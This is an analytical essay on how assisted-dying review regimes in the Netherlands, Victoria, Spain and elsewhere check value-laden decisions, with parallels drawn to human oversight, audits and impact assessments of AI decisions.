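# Can procedural safeguards oversee value-laden decisions made by or with AI? Evidence from the review of assisted dying

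## What is a procedural safeguard, and what makes a decision value-laden?

A procedural safeguard is a required step, such as a second opinion, a form, a waiting period, a report or a review, meant to prevent or expose wrong decisions. Hospitals, courts and tax offices all use such steps. Governments and companies now also apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). For example, an official signs off what a system recommends, an auditor inspects the system, or a developer publishes its own estimate of the dangers. Some of the decisions these safeguards cover are value-laden, which means that the facts alone do not settle them because the answer depends on how one weighs competing values. Two people may agree on every fact of a case and still decide it differently without either being mistaken.

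Value-laden decisions are hard to check with a procedural safeguard. A reviewer can see whether a form is complete, and perhaps whether a diagnosis was sound, but it is much less clear how she could tell whether values were weighed well. Most rules for AI are too new to show how far procedures can oversee such decisions. The laws on assisted dying are older, and they subject this kind of judgment to forms and reviews.

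### Assisted dying and its laws

Assisted dying means ending a patient's life at the patient's request, either by a clinician's act (euthanasia) or by the patient's own act with prescribed drugs (assisted suicide). The two differ in who performs the last step. A patient who starts the flow of a drug through her own drip has administered it herself, according to the definition in *An introduction to voluntary assisted dying law, regulation and practice* (White, 2025). The law usually treats withdrawing life-sustaining treatment and giving strong pain relief that may shorten life as different from assisted dying, although White grants that the distinctions are unclear where they depend on what the doctor intended.

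Writers disagree about what to call the practice. Canadians say "medical assistance in dying", Americans often say "aid in dying", and Australians say "voluntary assisted dying", while the Dutch and Belgians still use "euthanasia". Words such as "suicide" and "dignity" imply a moral judgment, which is one reason many writers now prefer "assisted dying". White adds "voluntary" to emphasize the patient's choice. Some critics respond that this label obscures the role of doctors, who control access to that choice.

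Assisted dying would otherwise be a crime in most countries, so a law that permits it has to define an exception and its limits. Twenty years ago, only a handful of places had done so. *Barriers and Safeguards*, a 2026 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, counts fifteen countries and parts of two others. The most useful regimes for studying review are those of the Netherlands, Belgium, Canada, Oregon and the Australian states.

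In the Netherlands, a doctor may end the life of a patient who suffers unbearably and without prospect of improvement, whether or not death is near. The doctor must then report the case, and a regional committee reviews it. The health minister's letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026), puts the number of reported cases in 2025 at 10,341, or 5.97% of all deaths. Belgium's 2002 law is similar, but a single national body, the Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia (FCCEE), reviews the cases. The FCCEE's *Euthanasia* figures for 2025 show 4,486 cases, with death expected in the short term in about three quarters of them.

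Canada legalised assisted dying in 2016 and extended it in 2021 to people whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable. A mental illness alone does not qualify. Justice Canada's *Canada’s medical assistance in dying (MAID) law* describes a bill of October 2026 that would cancel a plan to let it qualify and would allow people to request assisted dying in advance.

Oregon and the Australian states confine assisted dying to people with a terminal illness. In Oregon a doctor prescribes the drug and the patient takes it. The Australian laws also let a health practitioner administer it, and some, including Victoria's, require an outside decision before the drug can be used.

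These regimes are hard to rank from strict to lax. *Barriers and Safeguards* found that some commentators called the Dutch system "really strict" while others called it "worryingly permissive". It therefore counts how many of twelve legal restrictions, from age limits to central reporting, each regime has. On that count Canada, which has a reputation for permissiveness, lands in the middle. The count is useful for seeing which restrictions each regime has, but it is a weak measure of overall strictness because it gives a waiting period of a day or two the same weight as a committee that can refuse the request. The Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank that takes no side on legalisation, compared fifteen jurisdictions and likewise found that a country could be stringent on one point and flexible on another.

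### The main kinds of safeguard

Eligibility criteria come first because they determine who may have an assisted death. They are the standard rather than a step, and Justice Canada lists them separately from its "procedural safeguards", but they are included here because the steps exist to apply them. *Comparative and Critical Analysis of Key Eligibility Criteria for Voluntary Assisted Dying* (White, Close and colleagues, 2021) groups the main criteria under capacity to decide, medical condition and suffering.

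The next safeguard is a second assessor, whose power differs between Canada and the Netherlands. In Canada, two independent doctors or nurse practitioners must each confirm that the patient meets every criterion, so either can stop the process. The Dutch consultant has no such veto. She must be independent of the first doctor and the patient, see the patient and write an opinion, but the code of practice of the Dutch review committees (the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, or RTE) states that it is not her task to give "permission". According to the RTE, a doctor who disagrees with the consultant may go ahead if the doctor can justify doing so to the committee later.

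A waiting period tests whether a patient's wish to die lasts. The Netherlands has none. *A Comprehensive Descriptive Matrix for the Restrictiveness of International Assisted Dying Programs* (2026) records a required wait of nine days in Victoria and, for patients who are not near death, a month in Belgium. In Canada, the assessment of a patient who is not near death must take at least ninety days. Waiting is a burden for people who are already dying. California cut its period from fifteen days to 48 hours in 2022, one of several changes that the Nuffield Trust attributes to the tension between adequate safeguards and timely access.

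Standard forms remind the decision-maker of each condition and leave a record for whoever reviews the decision. Canada requires a written request with an independent witness's signature. Austria requires a standardised document that the patient signs before a notary or a legal patient advocate. Dutch law accepts a spoken request, but the doctor must afterwards answer the questions in a model report.

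The remaining safeguards involve an outside body. Under prior approval, that body must issue a permit or decision before the act may go ahead. A single official does this in Victoria, and a board does it in New South Wales. Under retrospective review, the outside body checks the case after the act, mainly from documents. This depends on a duty to report, because a committee cannot examine a death it never hears about. Haitink and Jackson (2025), in *Models of oversight systems to regulate assisted dying*, observe that even where people agree that some control is needed, they have agreed very little on its form.

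### Facts, estimates and value judgments

Whatever form these checks take, the people who carry them out must answer very different kinds of questions. Some are about facts that can be checked, such as whether a second doctor saw the patient. The file either contains that doctor's report or it does not, and any two honest readers of the file will give the same answer.

How long a patient will live is an expert estimate. No document holds the answer and equally skilled doctors may disagree, but there is a correct answer, and time usually reveals it. Victoria's law requires such an estimate because the patient must be likely to die within six months, or within twelve if the disease is neurodegenerative. Comparing many of these forecasts with the dates of death can show whether doctors tend to underestimate or overestimate survival. Assisted dying prevents part of this comparison, because if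 a patient takes the drug in the third week, no one can learn whether she would have lived for six months.

Neither the file nor the passage of time can settle whether a patient's suffering is unbearable. The RTE's *Euthanasia in the Netherlands* calls unbearable suffering "a subjective notion", which depends on the patient's prospects, stamina and personality, so one person can bear what another cannot. Some laws treat it as an ordinary fact about the patient, on which she is the best witness. Queensland's law requires suffering "that the person considers to be intolerable", so a reviewer there needs evidence only of what the patient thought. Queensland's parliament made a value judgment when it decided that the patient's view should prevail. In the Netherlands, the doctor must also be satisfied that the suffering is unbearable, and it must be "palpable" to the doctor, seen from the patient's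 point of view. Someone other than the patient therefore has to make a value judgment about whether the suffering is enough.

A single criterion can contain all three kinds of question. Dutch law requires the doctor and the patient to conclude together that there is no reasonable alternative. Under the RTE's 2022 code, an alternative is reasonable if it would relieve the suffering significantly and within a reasonable time, and if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A doctor who lacks the expertise to judge this must consult a specialist or make sure that one has been involved, and must record it. The RTE's *EuthanasieCode* (2026) has since revised the 2022 code on a limited number of points.

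Suppose that a man with advanced cancer refuses another course of chemotherapy. The file should show whether his doctor discussed it with him and whether she asked an oncologist, which are matters of fact. The oncologist can estimate how likely the treatment was to ease his pain, and for how long. Whether four easier months are worth six weeks of nausea is a value judgment, which more medical knowledge will not settle. Under the code, the patient has "a large say" and sometimes "enough is enough", but refusing a reasonable alternative may be an obstacle to euthanasia, so the decision is not entirely his. A flawless file could contain a badly wrong forecast, and two committees given an excellent forecast could still disagree about whether the relief was worth the nausea.

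Even the criterion that sounds most medical, the absence of any prospect of improvement, involves some value judgement. According to the RTE, doctors can establish it "with a reasonable degree of objectivity". But they must also take into account the burden of the remaining treatments, and judging how much burden is too much requires more than medical knowledge.

The Dutch committees allow for the difference. They check three of the six due care criteria, the conditions a doctor must meet for euthanasia to be lawful, as matters of fact. For the other three, the RTE's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, describes what lawyers would call a reasonableness review. The committee examines how the doctor investigated the case and explained her decision, and asks whether she could reasonably have reached her judgment. This is a lower standard than requiring the judgment to be right.

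### The counterparts in AI

Decisions that involve AI raise the same mixture of questions: whether anyone tested the system before its release, how often it will err, and whether that error rate is acceptable given who will bear the errors. A reviewer can answer only the first by looking it up.

A decision made by AI takes effect without a person judging the individual case, as when a system rejects a loan application on its own. When a decision is made with AI, a person reads the system's recommendation and then chooses. The difference can be small in practice, because an official who accepts every recommendation adds little beyond formal approval. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, which is known as automation bias.

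Four devices correspond, roughly, to the safeguards of assisted dying:

- Human oversight is a requirement that a person can understand, question and override an AI system's output. Its nearest relative is the second assessor.
- An impact assessment is a written forecast, usually from before a system goes into use, of whom the system may harm and how.
- An audit is an inspection of a system or its results against some standard, preferably by people who did not build it. It often works like retrospective review.
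- A risk framework is a document that sets out how an organisation identifies, measures and responds to the risks of its AI systems. Where a developer writes its own, it is rather as if each doctor drew up her own due care criteria.

### Why assisted dying is a useful test

Assisted dying is a useful test mainly because it has a long record. The Dutch and Belgian laws have been in force for more than two decades, and in the Netherlands a committee reviews every death that a doctor reports. That is long enough to watch for a widening of criteria, meaning growth in who qualifies, whether through new law, court rulings, reinterpretation or changing practice. The stakes are also very high, because no later finding can undo a death. The people who designed these safeguards therefore had strong reason to take them seriously, and if the safeguards fail, lack of concern is unlikely to be the cause.

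More unusually, some countries survey deaths independently of the official reports. Researchers can use these surveys to estimate the reporting rate, which is the number of reported cases divided by the estimated number of all cases. A safeguard's sensitivity, the share of real breaches it detects, is harder to estimate because that requires some knowledge of the breaches it missed. Few safeguards, in medicine or elsewhere, have an independent count of the breaches they missed.

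The official record covers only the requests for assisted dying that doctors granted. The RTE has no figures on refused requests, which it thinks may outnumber the granted ones, so its reviews can identify deaths that should not have happened but not requests that were wrongly refused.

It is unclear how well this evidence applies to AI. In *Assisted dying in practice*, Scobie, Hutchings and colleagues (2025) drew on 258 sources from the same fifteen jurisdictions, but warned that differences in law, culture and health care limited what they could conclude for the United Kingdom. Applying the evidence to AI is probably harder than applying it to another country. A doctor decides about one patient she has met, and a committee can ask her to explain her decision. An AI system may apply the same flawed rule to thousands of people, and any explanation it produces may not describe how it reached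 its output. However, some differences make AI easier to review. An auditor can give an AI system the same case twice, with one detail changed, and see whether the output changes, which is impossible with a doctor's decision about a patient who has died.

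## How do reviewers check an assisted death, before or after it happens?

An outside body can review an assisted death afterwards, as the Dutch committees do, or decide beforehand whether it may go ahead, as in Victoria and Spain. The Dutch committees publish a summary of every breach they find, so readers can see in some detail what a review after the death detects.

### A Dutch case from report to verdict

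One of the cases the RTE decided in 2025 concerned a woman in her fifties with complex post-traumatic stress disorder and autism. The clinician treating her had been willing to explore her request for euthanasia and had asked a psychiatrist for a second opinion, but then left for another job. Her next clinician approached a different psychiatrist, who had experience with such requests and later ended her life. The two psychiatrists knew each other well, both privately and through work. The woman firmly refused to be assessed by anyone new, so her clinician asked the first psychiatrist to update his opinion.

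A Dutch doctor who has performed euthanasia must notify the municipal coroner, who sends a file to the RTE. The file contains the doctor's report, the consultant's report, parts of the medical record such as specialists' letters, a statement by the coroner and any written request from the patient. The doctor under review supplies most of the file. In the woman's case, the doctor wrote in her report that she knew the other psychiatrist.

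A secretary, a lawyer on the RTE's staff, reads the file first and gives provisional advice on whether it raises questions. Secretaries classified 95.29% of the files received in 2025 as raising none. Some kinds of case are automatically classified as raising questions, including those that involve a psychiatric disorder, advanced dementia or a minor, so the woman's file would have been too.

Three committee members (a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist) then judge the case. If the secretary saw no questions, the members read the file on a secure digital system and do not meet. The doctor under review receives a short letter stating, without reasons, that she met all the criteria. If a member has a question, the three can move the file to a meeting. They did this 65 times in 2025, for fewer than one in a hundred of the files that secretaries had passed as unproblematic. This could mean that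 the secretaries sort very well or that the members seldom look past the advice.

The share of files sorted as raising no questions rose from 80% in 2017 to 95.9% in 2022, according to the official evaluation of the Dutch act by Van der Heide, Legemaate, Onwuteaka-Philipsen and colleagues (2023), *Vierde evaluatie Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding*. The committees changed their sorting rules in those years, so the rise does not necessarily mean that doctors' files got better. Since mid-2019, for example, the committees have no longer counted a case of early dementia as raising questions if nobody doubts that the patient was able to decide.

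Cases that raise questions go to a committee that meets in person. Committees usually settle simple factual points by email or telephone. In 2025 they asked for a further written explanation in 18 cases and invited the doctor who had performed the euthanasia to an interview in 23, occasionally with the consultant. At most 41 cases therefore involved either step. A committee inclined to find a breach must invite the doctor to an interview and post its draft verdict in an online forum, where the members and secretaries of all five regions can comment. Committees sent 25 cases to the forum in 2025, and seven of them ended in a finding of breach, including the case of the woman with post-traumatic stress disorder.

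Staff shortages in 2024 left the RTE with a backlog. To clear it, the committees cancelled all their meetings for two months so that the secretaries could concentrate on sorting files, and they temporarily stopped publishing verdicts. In 2025 they assessed about 11,240 cases, over 900 more than they received. With three readers for each file and 54 members at the end of the year, that is more than 600 files per member. The RTE reports no loss of quality, but a count of breaches would be a poor way to detect such a loss.

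### Two standards of review

Of the six due care criteria, three get a factual check and three only a reasonableness review.

| Due care criterion | What the committee asks |
|---|---|
| The doctor was satisfied that the request was voluntary and well considered | Could the doctor reasonably have reached this view? |
| The doctor was satisfied that the suffering was unbearable and without prospect of improvement | Could the doctor reasonably have reached this view? |
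| The doctor informed the patient about the situation and the prospects | Did this happen? |
| The doctor and the patient concluded together that there was no reasonable alternative | Could the doctor reasonably have reached this view? |
| The doctor consulted at least one other, independent doctor, who saw the patient and gave a written opinion | Did this happen? |
| The doctor ended the patient's life with due medical care | Did this happen? |

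The difference comes from the wording of the law. Three of the criteria require the doctor to be convinced of something, which the RTE reads as leaving some room for judgment. The consultant's report often helps show that the doctor's conclusion was reasonable.

Van der Heide and colleagues describe a psychiatric case in which an independent psychiatrist thought the patient still had realistic treatment options, but the doctor and the consultant disagreed. The doctor argued that the options would not relieve the suffering enough and that the proposed treatment was risky and very burdensome. A psychologist with relevant expertise added that it could work only for a strongly motivated patient, and this patient no longer had the motivation or the strength. The committee found no breach, holding that a doctor may set aside an independent psychiatrist's opinion if she explains her reasons carefully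 and at length. It did not have to decide whether the treatment was worth trying. Another doctor could have refused the same patient, and a committee would have had no grounds to object.

Unlike in this case, the doctors involved usually agree. Van der Heide and colleagues studied 75 files from the categories that call for special caution: early and advanced dementia, psychiatric disorders, and the accumulated ailments of old age. The committees had found a breach in only one. When the doctor, the consultant and any outside expert agreed, the committees accepted their judgment. When someone dissented, the committees put much effort into weighing the arguments, and a doctor who had explained her reasons clearly, and preferably at length, had a good chance of avoiding a finding of breach.

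The committees discussed the most value-laden criterion, unbearable suffering, the least. In the psychiatric cases, they wrote about the patient's capacity to decide and the remaining treatments, but they seem to have regarded the suffering as evidently unbearable in almost every file. For advanced dementia, the researchers found it hard to establish whether the doctor could have known that the patient was suffering unbearably at the time. They thought the committees gave this question less weight than the patient's earlier written declaration.

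Some doctors find this kind of review superficial. Van der Heide and colleagues interviewed fifteen doctors, who all considered the system useful, but one general practitioner complained that the committees test only form, never substance. A specialist in elderly care called it a paper exercise in which anything she does not write down does not exist. She put more trust in the consultant, who sees the patient. Another general practitioner valued the paperwork because it forced him to think and follow a protocol.

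The complaint accurately describes what the committees do, but it is less clear that they should do otherwise. When they read the file, the patient is already dead, and none of them ever met her. If they substituted their own view of her suffering for her doctor's, they would be overruling someone who knew more than they did. Reasonableness review avoids that mistake, but it lets through any bad judgment that comes with good reasons.

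It also leaves room for practice to vary. *A closer look at regional differences in euthanasia practices in the Netherlands* (Ligtenberg, Boer and Groenewoud, 2025) uses notes that Boer made on about 3,700 files during nine years as the ethicist on a review committee. It compares municipalities in his region where euthanasia accounted for 4.3% to 7.5% of deaths with others where it accounted for 0.5% to 1.8%. In the municipalities with low rates, the consultant was a psychiatrist in 9% of cases, against 3% in the others. Both groups had the same law and the same regional committee. Earlier research linked the gap in euthanasia rates to age, church attendance, income and political preference, all of which may affect how many people ask for euthanasia, so the gap need not mean that doctors applied different standards. But a committee that judges one file at a time could approve every case in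 both groups without learning whether those standards differed.

### What the seven breaches were about

If Dutch review corrects value judgments, the seven breaches of 2025 should show evidence of it. Five concerned how the doctor ended the patient's life, one the consultation, and one the caution required with a psychiatric patient.

Three of the five technical cases involved a failed drip. In euthanasia the doctor first injects a drug that induces a coma and then a muscle relaxant that stops the breathing. If the needle has slipped out of the vein, the coma may be too light or may wear off, and the patient could wake up paralysed and feel herself suffocate. The doctor must then start again with a new needle and fresh doses of both drugs. One doctor put in a new needle but gave only the muscle relaxant, because he feared that the new needle would fail too. He took the woman's lack of reaction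 to the needle as proof that she was still in a coma. Another doctor gave a second dose of the coma drug through the same failed drip, and the procedure lasted 65 minutes. In the third case the doctor waited for the coma drug to work from under the skin, then injected the relaxant without repeating the coma check.

In the other two technical cases, a trainee gave an injection that the doctor should have given. In one, a married couple wished to die at the same moment, so their general practitioner asked a trainee doctor to inject the wife while he attended to the husband. In the other, a man with a personality disorder drank the lethal drug but was still breathing two hours later, and a trainee injected the muscle relaxant under the psychiatrist's supervision. The committee was satisfied that the man had not suffered from this. It still found a breach, because the doctor must carry out the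 entire procedure, but it found that the psychiatrist had met all the other criteria, including those on his request and his suffering.

The consultation case turned on the fact that the doctor had sat in on the consultant's conversation with a woman with dementia.

In the remaining case, of a woman with post-traumatic stress disorder, the committee came closest to overruling a doctor's value judgment. It formally found that the doctor had failed the three criteria that call for judgment, on the request, the suffering and the alternatives, but its reason was procedural. The doctor had never spoken to the second-opinion psychiatrist about his findings and had received only a brief confirmation through the clinician. The committee said that direct contact is essential if a doctor is to reflect critically on her own view, and that asking a psychiatrist is not meant as a formality. It did not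 find that the woman could have borne her suffering or that a treatment remained.

So none of the seven verdicts overturned a doctor's value judgment. The committees may not have seen an unreasonable judgment in 2025, as the doctors' decisions had already passed a consultant's review. Even so, we would expect this pattern from the two standards, because a missed coma check is easy to see in the file, while a poor judgment about suffering looks much like a good one if the doctor has explained it well.

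The technical breaches also show review working at its best, because the committees could address them with a precise rule, which nobody could write for how much suffering is unbearable. The committees kept seeing doctors improvise when a drip failed, so they consulted the Dutch medical association and adopted a new rule. Since 1 July 2025, an interval of thirty minutes or more between the coma drug and the last muscle relaxant counts as a breach, unless the doctor has given a new dose of the coma drug through a new, working drip. In its guideline, the association now tells doctors to start again if either drug has not worked within ten minutes.

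### What a low number of breaches can mean

Seven breaches in about 11,240 cases is a rate of 0.06%. This rate supports neither the conclusion that doctors are careful, which supporters of the Dutch law might draw from it, nor the conclusion that the committees approve nearly everything, which critics might draw.

To see why, leave aside false alarms, meaning verdicts of breach where there was none. The share of cases in which reviewers find a breach is then the share that really contain one, multiplied by the sensitivity of the review:

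finding rate = true breach rate × sensitivity

The RTE's figures give the finding rate. They do not give either of the other two numbers, and many combinations fit.

| If the review detects this share of real breaches | there were this many breaches | which is this share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 0.06% |
| 50% | 14 | 0.12% |
| 20% | 35 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 140 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 700 | 6.2% |

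The top of the table describes a system in which Dutch doctors almost never break the rules and the committees catch everyone who does. If the committees' sensitivity is 5%, they miss 133 breaches a year. In both cases, the committees would report seven breaches a year. A rise in that number could mean either that doctors had become careless or that reviewers had become more alert.

Leaving out false alarms probably makes little difference here. A committee must hear the doctor and consult the other regions before it can find a breach, so mistaken findings should be rare. If one or two of the seven findings were mistaken, the true numbers would be a little lower in every row.

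Using a single figure for sensitivity is a more serious simplification, because a committee is probably much better at noticing a missing consultation than a family's influence on the patient. Even detecting technical breaches depends on what doctors choose to disclose. In at least three of the seven cases, the doctor's own report mentioned the trouble with the drip, the trainee's role or the friendship with the psychiatrist. A doctor who wanted to hide such a fact might have left it out, which would have made the file look better.

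Mistaken value judgments are even harder to detect. If a committee asks only whether a judgment was reasonable, it will miss every judgment that was reasonable but wrong, however many there are. One may doubt that "wrong" has a definite meaning in such cases, but then it is equally doubtful that a lack of findings shows the judgments were right.

Outside information could narrow the range. The RTE could add invented files with known faults to its usual caseload and count how many its members noticed. This would measure sensitivity directly, at least for faults that show up on paper. A second committee could also judge a random sample of files without knowing the first verdict. This would show how often reviewers disagree, although both committees may miss the same faults.

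### Approval before the death

A body that must approve an assisted death beforehand can prevent a wrongful one. Dutch committees review cases after the patient has died, so finding a breach cannot help that patient.

In Victoria, the doctor applies for a permit after the medical assessments are complete. From the start of the law until June 2022, 1,545 people applied for access, doctors submitted 1,123 permit applications, and the state issued 1,035 permits, according to *Access still an issue, new VAD report shows* from Go Gentle Australia, a group that campaigns for assisted dying. The 88 applications that did not lead to a permit include those still pending and those of patients who died or withdrew. The state therefore refused at most 8% of permit applications, and probably well under that. Far more people dropped out before the permit stage than during it.

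A low refusal rate, like a low breach rate, is hard to interpret. Two medical assessments may already have removed nearly everyone who did not qualify, or the official may approve any application with complete forms. Reviewing cases before the death does not make it easier to measure what share of ineligible cases the review catches.

Under Spain's 2021 euthanasia law, each region has a commission that reviews requests before the death. Its president appoints a doctor and a lawyer to examine a request that the patient's own doctors have approved. They may read the medical record and speak to the patient, and they have seven days to report. If the two disagree, the full commission decides. This is about as much as an outside body can do to check the doctors' account, and a committee that reviews cases after the death cannot speak to the patient. But the commission must still decide how far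 to defer to the doctors. If it asks only whether they were reasonable, it will accept the same judgments as a Dutch committee, though it will do so before the patient dies.

England and Wales nearly adopted a third model. The original Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have required a High Court judge to take part in each case. Supporters called the bill's safeguards unparalleled and presented the judge's role as an important part of them, but an amendment replaced the judge with a multidisciplinary panel (Hedley, 2025, *A panel replaces a judge*). The House of Commons passed the bill by 23 votes in 2025, but it ran out of time in the House of Lords. The MP Lauren Edwards reintroduced it on 17 June 2026 (Bone, 2026, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*).

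The new version was almost identical. It would have let adults with less than six months to live apply for an assisted death if two doctors and an expert panel approved. The Commons rejected it on 11 September 2026 by 286 votes to 270, as the Associated Press reported in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England* (2026). Opponents doubted it would protect people from coercion, and the Royal College of Psychiatrists thought it left too many questions about people with mental illness unanswered. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and surgeon, told the house that when he judges whether a patient has six months to live, "I am as often wrong as I am right". If so, a panel that read the doctors' forecasts could have done little to improve them. In *Assisted dying’s journey through Parliament comes to a halt*, Mullock (2026) expects the debate to continue. The panel never heard a case, so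 there is no evidence of how it would have performed.

### Patients who die waiting

A check before the death takes time, which many of these patients do not have. Dutch review, which follows the death, took 37 days on average in 2025. In the municipalities that Ligtenberg and colleagues studied, with cases from 2008 to 2014, about four in five patients had an estimated thirty days or less to live when they received euthanasia. If the committees had needed to approve each death first, at their 2025 pace, most of those patients would have died before getting an answer. This comparison is uncertain because Boer estimated some of the life expectancies himself, and because cancer, which often leaves little time, now accounts for a smaller share of cases. A body that gives prior approval would also have to work faster, and Spain sets a deadline of seven days. Still, delays would affect patients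 under prior approval, whereas only doctors were kept waiting when the Dutch committees cancelled their meetings for two months.

In Victoria, 171 applicants died before receiving a permit in 2024–25, according to a summary of the Voluntary Assisted Dying Review Board's findings by APO, an Australian policy library. That is equal to about a fifth of the 837 requests the board (2025) recorded that year.

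Not all of these deaths can be attributed to the permit. Many Victorians ask very late. In the previous year's report, 15% of applications ended because the patient died within two weeks of first asking (Voluntary Assisted Dying Review Board, 2024), and even a quick procedure might not have been quick enough for them. Some of the 171 may not have qualified, and some may have asked mainly for the reassurance of having the option. The delay also included time spent finding willing doctors and completing their assessments, so the count measures the burden of the whole procedure.

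Other rules add to that burden. In 2024–25, Victoria still prohibited health practitioners from raising the subject of assisted dying, so patients had to know enough to ask. A ban on telehealth meant that doctors and patients had to hold the necessary consultations in person. This matters most in rural and regional areas, yet people there made up 36% of applicants in 2023–24, compared with 22% of the population, so the ban evidently did not keep them from applying. It may have made the process slower or more exhausting for them, which a count of applications would not show.

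When review happens after the death, patients don't have to wait for an official answer, but they still have to undergo the assessments that reviewers will later look for. Review also makes work for their doctors. When Van der Heide and colleagues surveyed 131 Dutch doctors about reporting a case, 20% found the procedure time-consuming and 15% found it a burden, although most described it as neutral.

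These harms seldom count as errors of the safeguard. The RTE publishes a verdict when a doctor helps a patient die without consulting anyone. But when an eligible patient dies in the way she had hoped to avoid because the last signature came a week late, no one has broken a rule. A body that answers only for deaths it should have stopped has a reason to ask for one more document or opinion, but little reason to consider how the delay will affect the patient.

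The case of the woman with post-traumatic stress disorder shows how hard this is to avoid. Her clinicians spared her an assessment by a new psychiatrist because they thought it would be too much for her, and this led to the breach. The committee pointed out that her doctor could have chosen a consultant who was also a psychiatrist, so that one visit would have met both requirements.

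## Can reviewers tell whether a patient was pressured?

Assisted dying laws require the patient's request to be voluntary. Dutch review committees found seven breaches in 2025, but in none of these cases did they find that someone had pressured the patient into asking. How reassuring that is depends on what counts as pressure and whether the committees could have noticed it.

### Four kinds of pressure

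A patient can be pressured to ask for an assisted death in several ways. For example, a widow with advanced cancer might live with a son who threatens to stop looking after her unless she asks. He might instead complain every evening about his exhaustion and the cost of her carers until she asks for the sake of some peace, which lawyers would call undue influence if it overcame her own will. Or he might want her to live, but she asks because she feels a duty not to burden him with another year of nursing her. If she has no son, she might ask because a nurse comes only twice a week and her pain relief often arrives late. The pressure then comes from a lack of care or money.

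A threat is coercion on any definition, but undue influence is harder to define. The Assisted Dying Review Panel's *Interim Report* (2026) contains an analysis by three academics who advised the parliament of Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, on its draft law. They treat undue influence as coercion and take their test from English judgments. In one, the test is whether the patient means what he says or is only saying it for a quiet life. In another, the court held that influence can be undue even if nobody intends harm.

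Official guidance elsewhere varies in what it counts as pressure. South Australia's guidance for health practitioners defines coercion as persuading someone by dishonesty, force or threats. The son's complaints may be honest, in which case they would not be coercion under this definition, however much they wore his mother down. Austria's guide uses a broader test, which lets an assessor assume pressure if the main motive for the decision clearly comes from someone else's emotional or financial interests. Whichever definition applies, the assessor has to judge where the son's behaviour falls between ordinary family conversation and bullying. Relatives' views affect almost everyone who makes such a decision, so influence alone cannot disqualify a request.

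The law does not generally treat a patient's sense of duty to spare others as coercion. The Assisted Dying Review Panel's advisers defend this position, arguing that a patient who feels like a burden may still choose autonomously, provided that she has capacity, the choice fits her wider values and nobody has manipulated her. Other writers they cite call this feeling "internalised coercion" because frailty and dependence feed it. The two sides disagree about where the wish comes from. A mother who has always put her child first is acting in character when she does so again. A woman whose family has told her for years that she costs too much may sincerely believe it, and she would give the doctor the same answer as the mother.

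People disagree more about whether a lack of care can amount to coercion. In January 2025, Rachel Clarke, a palliative care doctor who does not oppose assisted dying in principle, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee on the original bill for England and Wales. She said that if good care is unavailable, society is coercing patients into their choice (transcript on Parallel Parliament). None of the definitions above covers this, because each requires a person who exerts the influence.

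Practitioners in Ontario must consider whether social conditions are inducing a request for assisted dying, according to the Office of the Chief Coroner's *Navigating Vulnerability in Non-Reasonably Foreseeable Natural Deaths* (2024). The report describes how the province's Death Review Committee discussed three deaths. The committee has 16 members from fields such as law, medicine, ethics and social work, and it does not seek consensus or count votes. The coroner's staff selected the three cases because they raised difficult issues, so they cannot show how common such deaths are, although the coroner calls their themes "not uncommon".

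One of the three, Ms B, was in her fifties and had a severe sensitivity to chemicals and a history of psychiatric hospital care. She spent years looking for housing she could tolerate. A human rights tribunal allocated money to renovate her apartment, but the work did not relieve her symptoms enough, and one remaining option was to live in a small hypoallergenic space. Her isolation contributed greatly to her request. Many committee members would not have found her eligible because they saw psychiatric problems or an unmet social need behind the request. Others thought she would have kept suffering in any home. Most agreed that her practitioners had made significant efforts to solve the housing problem, so more detailed records would probably not have ended the disagreement.

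Better care does not always change a patient's decision. In Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Seventh sitting)* (2025), Liz Reed describes her brother, who was dying in Australia at 39. He postponed his assisted death after moving from a hospital to a well-funded hospice, but later made the same decision again.

### The missing witness

Sarah Cox leads an association of palliative care doctors, most of whom oppose legalisation. She told the Commons committee that doctors can identify obvious coercion but not always subtle coercion, and added, "After the event, there is nobody to tell us about coercion." Reviewers who examine a case after the death rely on the file, most of which the clinicians under review wrote.

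This would be a problem even if every clinician were honest. Suppose the widow assures her doctor that the decision is her own, and the doctor believes her. The doctor truthfully records a voluntary request, and the reviewer finds nothing wrong with the record, but neither has noticed the pressure from her son. A doctor who had noticed it would presumably have stopped the process. So in most cases that reach a reviewer, the clinicians saw no pressure, whether or not there was any.

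Pressure can also come from a clinician. Another of the three Ontario cases concerned Mr A, a man in his forties with inflammatory bowel disease, a history of mental illness and ongoing misuse of alcohol and opioids. He depended on his family for housing and money. During an assessment, a psychiatrist asked him whether he knew about assisted dying and told him about it. The practitioner who provided his assisted death drove him to the place where he died. Some committee members thought the drive could have put pressure on him, while others found it helpful and compassionate. The practitioner recorded that the family had concerns, but the file contained nothing from the family and no explanation of why nobody had consulted them.

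Relatives are not among the main contributors to a Dutch file, though they are the obvious alternative witnesses. A relative who applied the pressure is unlikely to report it, and some patients have no close relative. In Ontario in 2023, 90% of patients whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable named a spouse, sibling or child as next of kin, compared with 73% of those whose natural death was not reasonably foreseeable, a group that includes Mr A and Ms B.

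### The private interview

Nobody can question the patient afterwards, so someone has to do it beforehand, without the people who might be influencing her. In the Netherlands this is the consultant's job. According to the RTE, the law intends the consultant to see and, if possible, speak with the patient alone, so that she can talk freely to a doctor who has had no part in the process. The doctor who will perform the euthanasia must not be present. Relatives may attend in exceptional cases, for example if the patient would otherwise panic or the consultant could not understand her speech, but they must not take part in the substance of the conversation.

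Marie-José Burger, an ethicist on one of the Dutch committees, explains that a patient may not speak freely if she so much as makes eye contact with a relative or her own doctor. The patient may think her death would be best for everyone, or may not want to go back on an earlier choice. The doctor's presence can also inhibit the consultant, who needs to feel free to keep asking questions.

Reviewers cannot see whether a patient's will was free, but they can look for a statement that she had the chance to speak with the consultant alone. In 2025 the RTE noticed that consultants regularly did not speak with the patient in private. In several cases the doctor who was to perform the euthanasia sat in on a conversation with a consultant or another independent expert. One of these was the consultation case among the seven breaches. Some consultants also did not report whether any part of the conversation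 had been private, so the committee could not tell from their reports whether the safeguard had worked.

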